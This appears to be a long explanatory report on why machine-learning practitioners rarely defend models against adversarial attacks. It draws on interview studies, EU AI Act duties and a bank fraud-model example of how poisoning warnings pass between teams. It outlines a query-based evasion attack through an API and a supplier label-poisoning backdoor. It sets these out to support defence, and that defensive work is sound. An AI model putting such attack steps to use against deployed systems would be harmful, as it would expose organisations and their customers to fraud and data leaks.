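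Some teams can decide without knowing p. If an attack could cost the bank only 250,000 euros, the threshold would be 120%, and the checks would cost more than they saved even if an attack were certain every year. If an attack could cost 50 million, the threshold would fall to 0.6%, and the bank would need a very good reason to believe it was safe enough to skip the checks. Similarly, a company that never lets outsiders query its model has little reason to pay for a defence against model stealing through queries.

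So practitioners are often right to give specialised defences a low priority, especially those that reduce a model's accuracy, if outsiders have little access to the model or little to gain from attacking it. This applies much less to fraud, spam and phishing detection, where criminals already earn money by getting past the model. Nor does it justify giving monitoring a low priority, because a team without monitoring can't find out if it has misjudged the risk. The bank could start cheaply by taking a random sample of the payments its model classified as genuine with high confidence and checking them again a few months later, when cardholders have had time to complain.

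## Interviews with 21 practitioners: why defences are not put in place

A team may have no defence even when one would clearly be worthwhile. Earlier studies mostly attributed this to a lack of knowledge. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners to find out what causes that lack, and what else stops practitioners from judging their own risk and acting on it. Nearly half of those interviewed did not know of adversarial machine learning (AML), and only one had put a defence in place.

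### A job advertisement that did not mention security

The researchers recruited participants on Upwork, offering 89 dollars for a 90-minute interview. Applicants needed at least a year's experience in a company building predictive models or gathering data for them. The researchers invited 23 people but excluded two whose interviews showed they lacked this experience, leaving 21. Interviews lasted 80 minutes on average, twice as long as in the drawing study. They began with the participant's background and current project, then covered security in general, and turned to AML only at the end, so the researchers could see who brought up security unprompted.

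The participants lived in 14 countries and were between 23 and 37 years old, with a median of three years' experience. Two had a doctorate, whereas in the drawing study nine of the 14 people who gave their background had one. The payment gave people with no interest in security a reason to take part, which makes the sample more useful than one of volunteers for a security survey, though it probably includes too few senior staff. The researchers also did not speak to the participants' managers or security colleagues.

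Three authors coded the transcripts in two rounds. In the first, two people independently labelled each transcript by topic and compared their labels, which differed only where one of them had missed a remark. In the second, the authors developed themes from the participants' remarks and revised them until they stopped changing. Because they were not trying to count obstacles, they did not calculate kappa, and the paper mostly uses "several" or "many" instead of numbers. The one clear count is that a single participant had a defence, which is weak evidence about practitioners in general. If the 21 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 23%.

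The labels P01 to P21 below are this study's own, so its P15 is not the P15 of the drawing study.

### Why so few had learned about attacks

More new work appears in machine learning than anyone can follow, and P10 thought that people came across things partly by chance. When participants set out to learn something, it was mostly because a project, an employer or a degree required it, and these requirements almost never included attacks on models.

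Clients or managers often set project requirements, and participants doubted that these people would know or care about AML. Only P07, who worked for a defence contractor, could recall an assigned task that explicitly took AML into account.

Several participants had learned about security only through company training. P03 remembered advice not to leave passwords on sticky notes. P15 had taken security certifications, but only to convince big clients that the company took data privacy seriously. In 2023 the researchers knew of no commercial certification in AML.

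Three participants had learned about the subject in master's programmes. Two of their courses consisted mostly of reading research papers, and the third had two or three lectures on data privacy. All three participants could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms.

Participants who turned to research papers on their own found them hard to use. P02 had to read a paper three or four times because it assumed too much prior knowledge, and P20 had no time to read them all. P03 complained that papers rarely explained whether a technique was feasible in practice. P07, who read papers regularly, guessed that one practitioner in ten could read them.

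Podcasts, blogs and social media were easier to understand, and some participants had heard of AML only through them, usually by accident. These sources covered attacks more than defences. P03 said that practitioners often start with a blog post and then study the subject in more depth, but nobody reported doing this with AML.

Colleagues recommended courses and explained difficult papers, but only P07 had colleagues who specialised in ML security. Companies also held hackathons and lunchtime talks to introduce staff to new ideas. P13's company wanted these talks to cover a wide range of topics, but P13 could not remember one on security.

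Some participants had also assumed that there was nothing to learn. P13 considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". P05 worried that data might leak but saw no risk specific to models. After hearing about the attacks, P14 wanted to look for a course, while others still considered the attacks outside their field.

The name "adversarial machine learning" led some participants to confuse it with generative adversarial networks, in which one model generates data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* may reflect the same confusion, since it begins its review of defences with these networks and describes them there only as a way to generate data.

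### What accuracy scores leave out

Almost all participants tested their models, but only one had tested a model for weaknesses that an attacker could use. The others relied on accuracy or similar measures, which describe performance on ordinary data. For n test examples, with inputs x₁ to xₙ and correct answers y₁ to yₙ, the accuracy of a model f is

accuracy = (number of i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

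To measure resistance to evasion, the tester also has to consider every change δ that an attacker could make to an input:

robust accuracy = (number of i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed δ) / n

Suppose the bank's fraud classifier gets 95 of 100 test payments right, but an attacker could alter 60 of those 95 so that the classifier gets them wrong. Its accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 35%. A second classifier with the same accuracy might have a robust accuracy of 80%, and the usual test report would show no difference between them. Testers can't try every allowed change, so they run known attacks, and a stronger attack may later give a lower robust accuracy.

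Some participants also tested their models by hand. P05 asked colleagues to enter anything they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke the model. This comes close to red teaming, although P05 had seen no risk specific to models. But most manual tests looked for accidental errors, such as negative numbers or unexpected formats. These tests could find crude weaknesses but would probably miss an input that an attacker had carefully calculated. Security teams had tested the infrastructure around some participants' models, but not the models themselves.

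Nobody reported monitoring a live model for attacks. P10 waited for clients to complain about errors, and P15's team compared its current data with data from a month earlier. Some participants did not monitor their models at all.

A comparison like P15's can show that something has changed, but not why. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change because of an attack or because of natural causes, such as a shift in the data. Small attacks may not show up at all. If an attacker sends 500 of the 100,000 queries a service receives in a month, that is 0.5% of the traffic, too little to noticeably change most monthly averages.

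### P15: an attack that supposedly needed the backend

P15 was an engineer with two years' experience at a company that built data science systems for clients and offered its models through an API. P15 knew that adversarial examples were a danger but thought an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's backend, its internal servers, and change the data there. Anyone who got that far could do worse things, so P15 was not very worried. (The quotation appears under P03's label in the slides by Mink and colleagues, but the paper attributes it to P15.)

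The reasoning is sound for an attack that alters stored data. An adversarial example, however, is an input, and the API exists to receive inputs. Suppose the model takes d numbers and returns a score f(x). An attacker sends an input x, then sends it again d times, each time increasing a different number by a small amount h. For number i, the attacker calculates

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

where eᵢ means that only number i changes. After d + 1 queries, the attacker knows roughly how the score responds to each number, can change them all in the useful direction, and can start again from the new input. For a model with 20 numbers, ten rounds take 210 queries and no access to the backend. The attack is harder if the API returns only a yes or no, or if the attacker can't change some of the numbers.

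The authors conclude that P15's system was vulnerable and that P15 did not know it. They are right that P15 had the wrong threat model, but nobody attacked the system to find out how weak it was. P15 also did not say what the models were for, so it is impossible to tell who would gain from fooling them.

The interview may have contributed to the mistake. Mink and colleagues adapted their definition and examples of AML from the drawing study, which reports that its description of backdoors misled a participant. The researchers noticed that several of their own interviewees formed wrong ideas during the introduction and gave them up only after a detailed discussion. A short written definition, such as one in an awareness survey or a company training course, may therefore leave people with the same wrong ideas.

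### P08: a security team and a client with an account

P08, a data scientist and manager in banking with seven years' experience, called the security team the "first line of defense". The organisation trained models on sensitive financial data to predict things such as property prices and credit scores, and clients could send in details and receive predictions. P08 worried most about data breaches and believed the organisation was already covered.

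Suppose one of those clients wants to know whether a certain person's record was in the training data. The client logs in with a valid account, sends many similar queries and compares the answers. This involves no break-in for the security team to detect.

Differential privacy would address this problem directly by adding randomness to training. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of models that training might produce. Training satisfies the definition with parameter ε if

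Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S]

If a client initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the record was in the data, their certainty either way can never exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 73% for ε = 1 and about 52% for ε = 0.1, but the smaller ε requires far more randomness in training and usually makes the predictions less accurate.

Mink and colleagues write that an untrustworthy client can extract data from such a system unless it has ML-specific defences. This is slightly overstated, because how much leaks depends on the model and on how precise its answers are. A bank's client may also have signed a contract and have a reputation to lose. But P08 gave none of these reasons and relied only on the security team.

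P08 also called that team "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it, according to a different part of the paper. This makes the misjudgement more serious, because P08 had no way of knowing whether the security team considered the model part of its job.

### Four answers to the question of who is responsible

In most of the other workplaces, too, responsibility for protecting models was unclear. P17 thought it was the security programmer's job, P01 mentioned web development, P11 the security or IT staff, and P20 the company's owner. P02 knew of nobody responsible, and P09 said that "nobody cares about this" in the companies where they had worked. Only one participant reported a dedicated AML team. Some participants did a little of the work anyway. P20, for example, removed private information from a dataset without being told to. Others, such as P11 and P14, did only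 what their company's rules required.

These answers show what the participants knew, not necessarily how their companies had divided the work. A data scientist with two years' experience may never have heard of a security colleague who checks the models. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, most respondents could say who was responsible, though some answered "nobody". But when participants name a security team they have never spoken to, as P08 did, the work may not be getting done even if it is in someone's job description.

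Teams within the ML pipeline were also isolated from each other, which makes it harder to guard against backdoors. P02, for example, trained models on clients' data without knowing whether the data engineers had taken any security measures.

Participants also expected a defence to compete with other goals:

- P17's projects had such short deadlines that there was no time or energy to develop defences.
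- P07 estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year.
- P11 thought a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money, and expected the security staff to adapt instead of the modellers.

P17 believed that customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse. Whether lower accuracy is acceptable thus depends on the risk, which most participants had no way to assess. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, about two thirds of the 12 professionals said security measures would affect accuracy most.

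Finally, no participant knew of any ready-made tool for defending or testing a model, although several existed, including CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. P01 would have searched for a Python package, and P13 would have started with the functions of Google Cloud. More people recognised such tools in the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, but that questionnaire named the tools, while the interview participants had to recall them unprompted.

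### P07 and the specialists

The clearest exception is P07, who had six years' experience, analysed classified military data and worked with people who called themselves "cybersecurity ML experts". P07 said that attacks on models were a constant concern in this field, but that AML "sounds like a boogeyman" to many engineers elsewhere.

Even so, P07's clients often did not ask for protection. P07's team insisted on it and had to convince the engineers and sales staff of private data suppliers that such attacks were real. Some of these staff vaguely remembered reading a paper about the attacks. Clients in retail or property therefore seem unlikely to ask for protection unprompted.

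Only one participant had a defence, one had tested a model for weaknesses and one had a dedicated AML team. The paper doesn't identify them, but P07 is the most likely candidate for all three. If P07 is all three, the evidence that specialists lead to defences comes from a single workplace that also had determined opponents and probably a larger budget, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. No participant reported monitoring for attacks, yet P07 said of them "we see it all the time". The paper doesn't explain how P07's team saw them.

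### How one cause leads to the next

Mink and colleagues arrange the causes in a chain. People who never encounter AML can't assess their risk, people who can't assess it see no reason to act, and those who do want to act meet obstacles in the company. The evidence for each link differs:

| Link | What participants reported | What the authors infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody requires AML, so people don't learn it | Requirements guided their learning and left out AML | That requiring it would lead people to learn it |
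| Clients and managers don't know AML, so they don't require it | Their opinion of clients and managers, and P07's experience with suppliers | That this holds in other companies |
| Courses and media concentrate on attacks, so people know no defences | P08's description of podcasts, and three former students who could not describe a defence | That the sources caused the gap |
| A wrong threat model leaves weaknesses open | The misjudgements of P15 and P08 | That their systems were open to attack |
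| Without tests and monitoring, teams can't judge their risk | Almost nobody tested and nobody monitored for attacks | That better information would change decisions |
| Isolation and unclear responsibility leave defences undone | No contact with other teams, and different views on who should act | That contact and a named person would lead to a defence |
| Time, money and accuracy stand in the way | What they expected to happen | That these would stop a team that tried |

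The evidence in the last row is weaker than it looks. Only one participant had ever put a defence in place, so the participants were mostly predicting what would get in the way. A team that had tried and given up might have named other obstacles, such as a tool that did not work with its software.

These causes can also reinforce each other. A company without monitoring finds no attacks, so its managers see no reason to require protection, and nobody learns how to monitor. The paper doesn't describe this cycle, but it is consistent with the reported findings.

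Two participants faced several of these obstacles at once. P08 learned about attacks from podcasts that explained little about the models, concluded that the existing protection was enough, and relied on a security team that P08 never worked with. P15 studied security only to satisfy clients, pictured the wrong kind of attacker, and did not know what the company's other teams were doing. These cases fit the study's explanation but can't prove that one obstacle caused the next.

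Awareness alone is not enough. Nearly half of the 21 practitioners did not know of AML, so at least 11 did, and no more than one of those 11 had a defence. If the same proportion applied to the other ten, telling them about AML would produce about one more defence. But some of the 11 knew very little, and thorough training might achieve more than hearing about AML on a podcast.

### Would the recommendations help?

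Mink and colleagues recommend changes at several points in the chain but did not test them. They rely mainly on research about ordinary software, which found, for example, that app developers who involved a security expert released security updates more often.

Assigning responsibility takes little effort and suits people like P11 and P14, who do what their company's rules require. But the paper cites research on software teams in which people left security to the designated expert and stopped thinking about it. It therefore recommends both explicit tasks and a shared effort. A team could combine the two by assigning a security task at each step. In the bank, the data engineer could check where the fraud labels came from, the data scientist could run known attacks before each release, and the ML engineer could review the query logs. A specialist could advise all three without doing their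 checks for them. The paper also recommends security champions, enthusiasts who promote security within their team.

A Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) that covers ML would put security tasks into the project schedule, which would address P17's complaint about time. Kumar and colleagues proposed this in 2020 to help find and fix weaknesses. Mink and colleagues add that regular discussions would teach people about the attacks. Microsoft extended its SDL to AI in February 2026, but the announcement doesn't show that development teams follow the process.

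Monitoring is the easiest recommendation to justify because it can run outside the model and need not reduce accuracy. P15's company could count how many nearly identical queries each account sends in an hour. The 500 queries that disappear in a monthly average of 100,000 would then stand out, unless the attacker spread them over many accounts or sent them slowly. Somebody would have to read the alerts, and the stored queries may contain personal data, a risk also noted in the paper. Monitoring would also help to break the circle, since a company that detects attacks has a reason to pay for other defences.

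The argument for building defences into popular libraries is that people would find them where they already look. P10 thought that a mention by TensorFlow would spread the idea widely. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, however, many respondents knew TensorFlow Privacy by name but very few had used any such library, which gives some reason for doubt. Practitioners would also still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy. Some of the analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed already assumed that TensorFlow's algorithms were secure, and built-in defences could strengthen that assumption.

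More recent work suggests that the underlying problems remain. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concludes that the security of ML systems still depends largely on what individual practitioners know, partly because standards are inadequate. Its evidence on awareness comes from earlier studies, including the Berlin survey of 2020, rather than a new measurement. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and Selbst (2026) reviewed five years of research on how companies handle the wider social risks of AI and found that practitioners still lacked training, consistent support from their organisations, and methods that suited their daily work. Security is a different field, but the obstacles are similar enough to suggest that those in security don't come only from the technical difficulty of AML.

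### EU law as a reason to act

Several participants learned about security only because their employer or a client demanded it. A legal duty could therefore change what they do even if it did not change what they think of the risk. The EU's AI Act now includes such a duty in *Article 15*, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's online summary of *Article 15* lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality.

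The article calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate". A company with no monitoring could struggle to argue that it can detect an attack. But a company has to know its risks before it can decide which measures are appropriate, and most participants were unable to assess risk. A provider with P08's view of the threat might sincerely conclude that its existing protection was enough.

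The law also affects the division of work. According to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the draft law, the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole system, not only its models. A data science team can't meet it without the people who run the servers and collect the data. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Such a framework would at least document who is responsible, a question to which four people gave four different answers.

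None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, set two dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The dates were changed partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards would also give managers and clients something specific to require in a project, so the delay prolongs the lack of requirements at the start of the chain.

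Many systems will remain outside the law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring for loans as a high-risk use, so the law could cover a model like the one P08 described if a bank used it in the EU. But Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The bank in the running example would therefore have these duties for a credit-scoring model but not for its fraud classifier, although criminals have a more obvious reason to attack the classifier.

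For a model that is covered, the law changes the calculation of whether a defence pays for itself. Let q be the yearly chance that an authority fines the bank for having no defence, and F the size of the fine. The defence then pays for itself when

p × e × L + q × F > C

The defence in the earlier example cost 150,000 euros a year and averted half of a 2 million euro loss. At a 5% yearly chance of attack, it saved only 50,000 euros a year on average. If the bank also faced a 2% yearly chance of a 5 million euro fine for not having the defence, avoiding that fine would add an average of 100,000 euros to the yearly saving, and the defence would break even. Both figures for the fine are invented, and the actual chance of a fine will depend on how closely authorities check. A company might also find it cheaper to document a defence than to run one.

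The amended AI Act does less than the original to get AML into company training. The Act first obliged organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Since July 2026, they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Neither version requires data scientists to learn about poisoning or evasion. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, describe the original duty as a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

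Systems already in use when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. A private bank that puts a credit-scoring model into service in November 2027 can therefore run it without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the model's design. Routine retraining on new data probably would not count as such a change.

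## How risk information passes between data scientists, engineers, security staff and managers

Suppose the bank buys labelled payments from a supplier and adds them to its own data before each retraining. On Monday, a data engineer notices that this week's file contains 400 gift-card payments of exactly 49.90 euros, all labelled "genuine". Normally about 3% of such payments, or 12 in 400, are fraudulent. The records could be the start of a backdoor in the next model, which the bank plans to release on Friday. Only one manager can stop the release, and the engineer has never worked with her. Any warning that reaches her will come through a data scientist, an ML engineer and the security staff.

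Researchers have interviewed many practitioners about how data, requirements and test results pass between them in ordinary projects, but no published study seems to have followed a security warning through a company. Whatever gets lost in those ordinary exchanges would probably get lost from a security warning too.

Two of these studies are especially useful. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 45 people at 28 organisations, including several people from the same organisation where possible, to hear more than one side. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries who used AI in fields such as healthcare, farming and lending. Both studies cover the people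 who build models much better than those who approve releases. The first included only five managers, and the second included one programme manager and 17 start-up founders. Neither lists security staff among its participants.

### From the supplier to the data engineer

Several people told Nahar and colleagues that a data source had changed its structure, meaning or mix of records without notice, and that their own team had not checked its assumptions about the data. The researchers found few written agreements about what data should look like, even when a company paid someone to collect or label it. One participant had given several labelling companies the same unclear specification and received widely different labels.

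The bank's engineer therefore probably has no document showing how many gift-card frauds to expect or who may change a label. Only someone who remembers the earlier files would notice that this one looks wrong.

Sambasivan and colleagues studied what happens when such problems go unnoticed. They use the term "data cascade" for a fault in the data that causes problems later, often long after it was easy to fix. Forty-nine of their 53 participants had experienced at least one. In one robotics project, collaborators changed the structure of the data without understanding its context, and the team lost four months of medical data. Eleven participants had experienced cascades caused by poor documentation between organisations, which people mostly discovered by chance while looking through the records by hand.

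These accidents make a real attack harder to report because people are used to odd files having innocent causes. People other than attackers can also falsify data deliberately. In a few projects, field workers had made up data because they received no extra pay for collecting it or were paid per task.

The engineer can narrow down the causes before telling anyone. If 3% of these payments are normally frauds, and one payment's label does not depend on another's, the probability of finding none in 400 is

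0.97^400 ≈ 0.000005

or about 5 in a million, so chance is a poor explanation. The supplier might have sent the file before cardholders had time to complain, but then frauds would be missing from other kinds of recent payment too. If the rest of the file has its usual share, something specific to gift cards has changed, such as a labelling rule, a piece of software or the labels themselves. One participant in the study by Nahar and colleagues had set up automatic monitoring for shifts in data. Most of the organisations had no system for detecting changes in data quality.

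### From the data engineer to the data scientist

The engineer opens a ticket titled "label shift, gift cards". The data scientist trains a model on the file, runs the usual test and sees no drop in accuracy. This is unsurprising, because 400 wrong answers among a million test payments lower accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. If the test payments come from the same file, even that drop disappears, because the frauds carry false labels and the test counts a model that accepts them as correct.

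Sambasivan and colleagues found that practitioners generally judged their data indirectly, using accuracy and similar scores for the whole system, because they lacked measures of the data itself. The engineer wanted to know whether the labels were true, but the data scientist tested only whether the model agreed with them. Anyone who reads the ticket later will think the test answered the engineer's question.

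Checking the labels properly would take time and bring little credit. Participants described data work as slow and hard for others to see, whereas new models led to publications and better jobs. The data scientist may also have nobody to ask about the data. In some of the organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied, model builders could reach the people who collected the data only through the product team. One participant wished for a week or two with somebody who understood the data, because the team kept misinterpreting it and building on the mistakes. Mink and colleagues found similar isolation between teams.

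Better notes would help. Sambasivan and colleagues describe an aquaculture team that planned its data collection in advance and wrote detailed field notes. When a fault later appeared, a note recording when the crew took lunch helped the team diagnose it and save a large part of the dataset. The bank's engineer could similarly attach the fraud rates from earlier files and the results of the comparison with other payments. The data scientist would then have a reason to look at the 400 records instead of the overall score.

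### From the data scientist to the ML engineer and security staff

By Wednesday, the data scientist has looked at the records and is worried enough to write to two other teams: "Possible backdoor in the gift-card data. Model performance is unaffected."

Data scientists often use "performance" to mean accuracy, whereas many software engineers use it to mean response time. Nahar and colleagues give this as an example of how jargon causes misunderstandings, a problem they report for at least 17 of their 45 participants. An ML engineer who is told that performance is normal might check only the response times and agree. "Backdoor" can also be misunderstood. In the drawing study, some people took it to mean tampered software, so a security analyst might scan the servers, find no malware and close the case.

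The ML engineer may have access to the record of live payments, which is more useful. If somebody has already started trying 49.90-euro gift-card purchases with different cards, those attempts should appear in it. But only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any such data from their running systems, and the model builders couldn't always see it. The data scientist might not know the record exists, and the ML engineer has no reason to search it for gift cards.

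Three people have now looked into the warning and found nothing, but they checked only the model's accuracy, its speed and the servers. Nobody checked whether the labels were correct, so the manager could easily mistake these checks for three independent confirmations that the file is safe.

### From the team to the manager

Technical staff find it hard to convey bad news to managers even when no attack is involved. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024) cites Kim and colleagues' survey of data scientists at Microsoft, which found that respondents struggled to convey their insights to leaders and to get everyone involved to agree. One data scientist told Nahar and colleagues about a project manager who wanted to claim that a model produced no false positives. Someone who expects a model to be perfect will have trouble interpreting a warning that it might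 be wrong about one kind of payment.

The manager may also have no rule requiring her to stop. Requirements for models rarely went beyond accuracy and data security, and the security requirements usually came from the data's owner or the law. A file of false labels can satisfy both, as long as the model scores well and nobody leaks the data. Responsibility for the finished product was also unclear. Many model builders considered their work done once they delivered an accurate model, and several product teams had no plan for testing the complete system.

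Three participants reported that their teams had released models they considered below standard because they had run out of time, but another reported postponing or even cancelling releases.

The number of handovers also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has an 80% chance of passing on the essential point. The chance that it gets through three handovers is then 0.8³, or 51%. If everyone improves to 90%, this rises to 73%. If the engineer writes directly to the manager instead, it is 80% without anyone improving. A direct line therefore helps a lot, provided the engineer can write something the manager understands and can act on.

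### The mental models method

In *Risk Communication* (2001), Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues set out a method for writing messages about risk, usually for members of the public, who understand the hazard less well than experts do. Their basic rule is that a message "must focus on the things that people need to know but do not already". They found that people who write about risks break this rule surprisingly often.

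The method begins with what the experts know, drawn as an influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Morgan and colleagues let the reader's decision determine what goes into the diagram. The bank's manager has to decide whether to release the model on Friday, so her diagram might contain this chain:

someone can edit the supplier's labels → the file contains false labels → the model learns to accept certain payments → criminals make those payments with stolen cards → the bank loses money

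Refusing the file breaks the chain after the second step, and holding the release breaks it after the third. The message can leave out how a model learns an association from examples, because that doesn't affect her choice.

The next step is to find out what the audience already believes, which Morgan and colleagues consider as necessary as understanding the risk itself. They use open-ended interviews because a questionnaire can only reveal misunderstandings its author has thought of. An interviewer at the bank would ask managers what could go wrong with bought data and would mention poisoning only after they had answered. The drawing study used a similar method and found that some participants believed a poisoner must first break in.

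The researchers then compare the two pictures and look for gaps that would change a decision. For example, a manager who thinks poisoning requires a break-in will ask the security staff whether there has been one, and will release the model when they truthfully answer no. Another manager may decide correctly without ever having heard the word "poisoning" if she understands that a supplier's employee can influence the model by changing labels.

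A questionnaire then shows how common each misunderstanding is. At the bank, one question might be whether someone with no access to the company's computers could change how the fraud model behaves.

Finally, the writers draft a message, test it on people like its intended readers and revise it. Their own judgment can't replace the test. According to *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* in Issues in Science and Technology, people overestimate how well they understand one another, and do so more when their backgrounds and experience differ.

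The method takes far longer than the bank has between Monday and Friday, so the bank would have to do the interviews in advance and keep a tested template for the engineer to fill in. The method also works best when experts agree, but researchers dispute how easily an outsider can poison a bank's data. And it can only correct misunderstandings, so a manager who understands the risk may still release the model because her bonus depends on the release date.

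### One warning, written twice

The following two messages are illustrations and come from no study. The first is the kind of warning a worried engineer might send in a hurry:

> We found anomalies in the latest supplier data that may indicate data poisoning, a potential security risk that could affect model performance. We ask you to be careful with this data while we monitor the situation.

Nothing in it is false. But the manager can't tell what is wrong, how anyone could have done it, what it might cost or whether Friday's release is affected. "Be careful" isn't something she can do. A better version might be:

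> Please hold Friday's fraud model and keep the current one running for another week. The supplier's new file contains 400 gift-card payments of exactly 49.90 euros, all marked "genuine". Normally about 12 of them would be fraud. Anyone who can edit the supplier's labels could have caused this without breaking into our systems. If it was deliberate, the new model may accept stolen cards for this kind of payment, and our accuracy test would not show it. There may be a harmless explanation, such as a new labelling rule. I have asked the supplier and will tell you the answer by Thursday noon.

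This message gives the entry point (the supplier's labels), the access an attacker needs (permission to edit them), the consequence (the model accepts stolen cards) and the next action (hold the release). It also guards against the beliefs that poisoning requires a break-in and that good accuracy rules out poisoning, the two mistakes most likely to lead to a release.

It deliberately leaves out the 5-in-a-million figure because a reader could easily mistake it for the probability that the file is harmless. The figure is only the probability of seeing no frauds if nothing had changed, and a change could be harmless, such as a new labelling rule.

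The manager would find it more useful to know how much a delay and a backdoor would each cost the bank. Suppose keeping the old model for another week costs 20,000 euros in frauds that the new one would have stopped, while a working backdoor would cost 400,000 euros before anyone noticed. Holding the release pays off if the probability of a backdoor is above 20,000 / 400,000, or 5%, so she can justify the delay even if she thinks a backdoor is unlikely. If the delay cost 300,000 euros, the threshold would be 75%, and she could reasonably ask for more evidence before agreeing to it.

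### Nobody seems to have tested such warnings

The second version is more specific, but that doesn't prove it would lead to better decisions. Mink and colleagues recommend that reports about these risks avoid complicated terms and include steps the reader can take, but they say that how to communicate the risks this way is "an unexplored problem".

They wrote that in 2023, and the closest experiments since then have tested other things. *Panda or not Panda?* (2023) presents an interactive tool that shows learners how adversarial examples fool an image classifier. In one part of the evaluation, seven experts, six of whom had taught the subject, tried the tool and commented on it as both teachers and learners. Their comments can improve a lesson, but learners in a lesson don't have to make a decision about a release.

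*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether seeing how a model worked helped people diagnose attacks on it. The researchers installed smart radiator valves in the homes of 18 people for seven weeks. The heating system learned what temperatures its users wanted, and the researchers simulated attacks on it, for instance by feeding it malicious training data. Participants had to interpret a model rather than a colleague's message. The capture-the-flag exercises in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* also tested teaching.

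No experiment since 2023 appears to have given engineers or managers different versions of a warning and compared their decisions, though a company could have run one without publishing it. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by randomly giving practitioners either a vague or a specific warning and asking whether they would hold the release. If 40% of one group and 60% of the other would hold it, detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 100 people per group. That is fewer in total than the 271 who answered the survey on what outsiders can access. Some cases should be harmless, because a warning also fails if it makes people hold every release.

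### Seven ways to pass on a risk

A well-written message still needs a way to reach the right person. Companies have several, and each would help the bank at a different moment:

| Means | What it could do for the gift-card warning | Where it would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling session, where staff discuss who might attack a system and how | Introduce the engineer to the manager and agree in advance what would stop a release | Nobody may think of the supplier |
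| Security champion | Give the engineer someone to ask on Monday | The champion may know little about ML |
| Model documentation | Record which data the team used and how it tested the model | Out of date if nobody adds this week's file |
| AI bill of materials, a list of a system's datasets, models and software with their sources | Show which other models used the same supplier | Lists the file without showing that its labels are false |
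| Risk register, a list of known risks and who is responsible for each | Name the person who decides | A quarterly review comes too late for Friday |
| Red team report | Demonstrate that false labels can make this model accept stolen cards | Describes the model the team attacked, not the latest one |
| Shared incident report | Alert other customers of the supplier | Arrives after somebody has confirmed the problem |

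The best evidence is for security champions, though it comes from ordinary software development. Studies that Mink and colleagues reviewed found that champions made developers more aware of security, got them talking to security staff and led them to adopt more protections. Another study in their review found that recommendations from colleagues and the developer's own organisation were the most effective way to get people to use security tools. This suggests that the bank's engineer would follow a familiar teammate's advice more readily than a policy document. But Mink and colleagues warn that a champion may lack the expertise or resources to defend a model. They suggest that companies that can't afford a specialist should at least have someone on the security team with a better understanding of ML.

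The evidence for threat modelling also comes from ordinary software, where discussing possible weaknesses in workshops and team meetings helped developers think like attackers. Many sessions use a checklist called STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The 12 professionals in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* considered information disclosure and tampering the most critical of these for ML. False labels are a form of tampering, so with the checklist the engineer could describe them using a word that the security staff already use. Somebody would still have to point out that the tampering can happen at the supplier.

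Practitioners support documentation, but no study has compared teams with and without it. Eight participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues said that more formal requirements helped people understand one another. The researchers suggest starting with model cards, which are short descriptions of what a model is for and how well it works. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends documenting the whole system as well as its parts, with shared terms, an owner who approves each document and a record of changes. It also recommends that ML scientists write for every role instead of for each other. At the bank, that would mean explaining in advance what "performance" means.

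Participants in a study by Sambasivan and colleagues often had to guess where data came from or discard it because details were missing. A bill of materials could supply those details, but the study did not test whether one would have prevented the problem, and it would help only if somebody kept it up to date. The evidence for risk registers is also indirect. Mink and colleagues cite research on software teams in which security work was neglected over time in favor of other tasks unless somebody was explicitly assigned to it. A register can assign that work, but the person named in it must also have the authority to stop a release.

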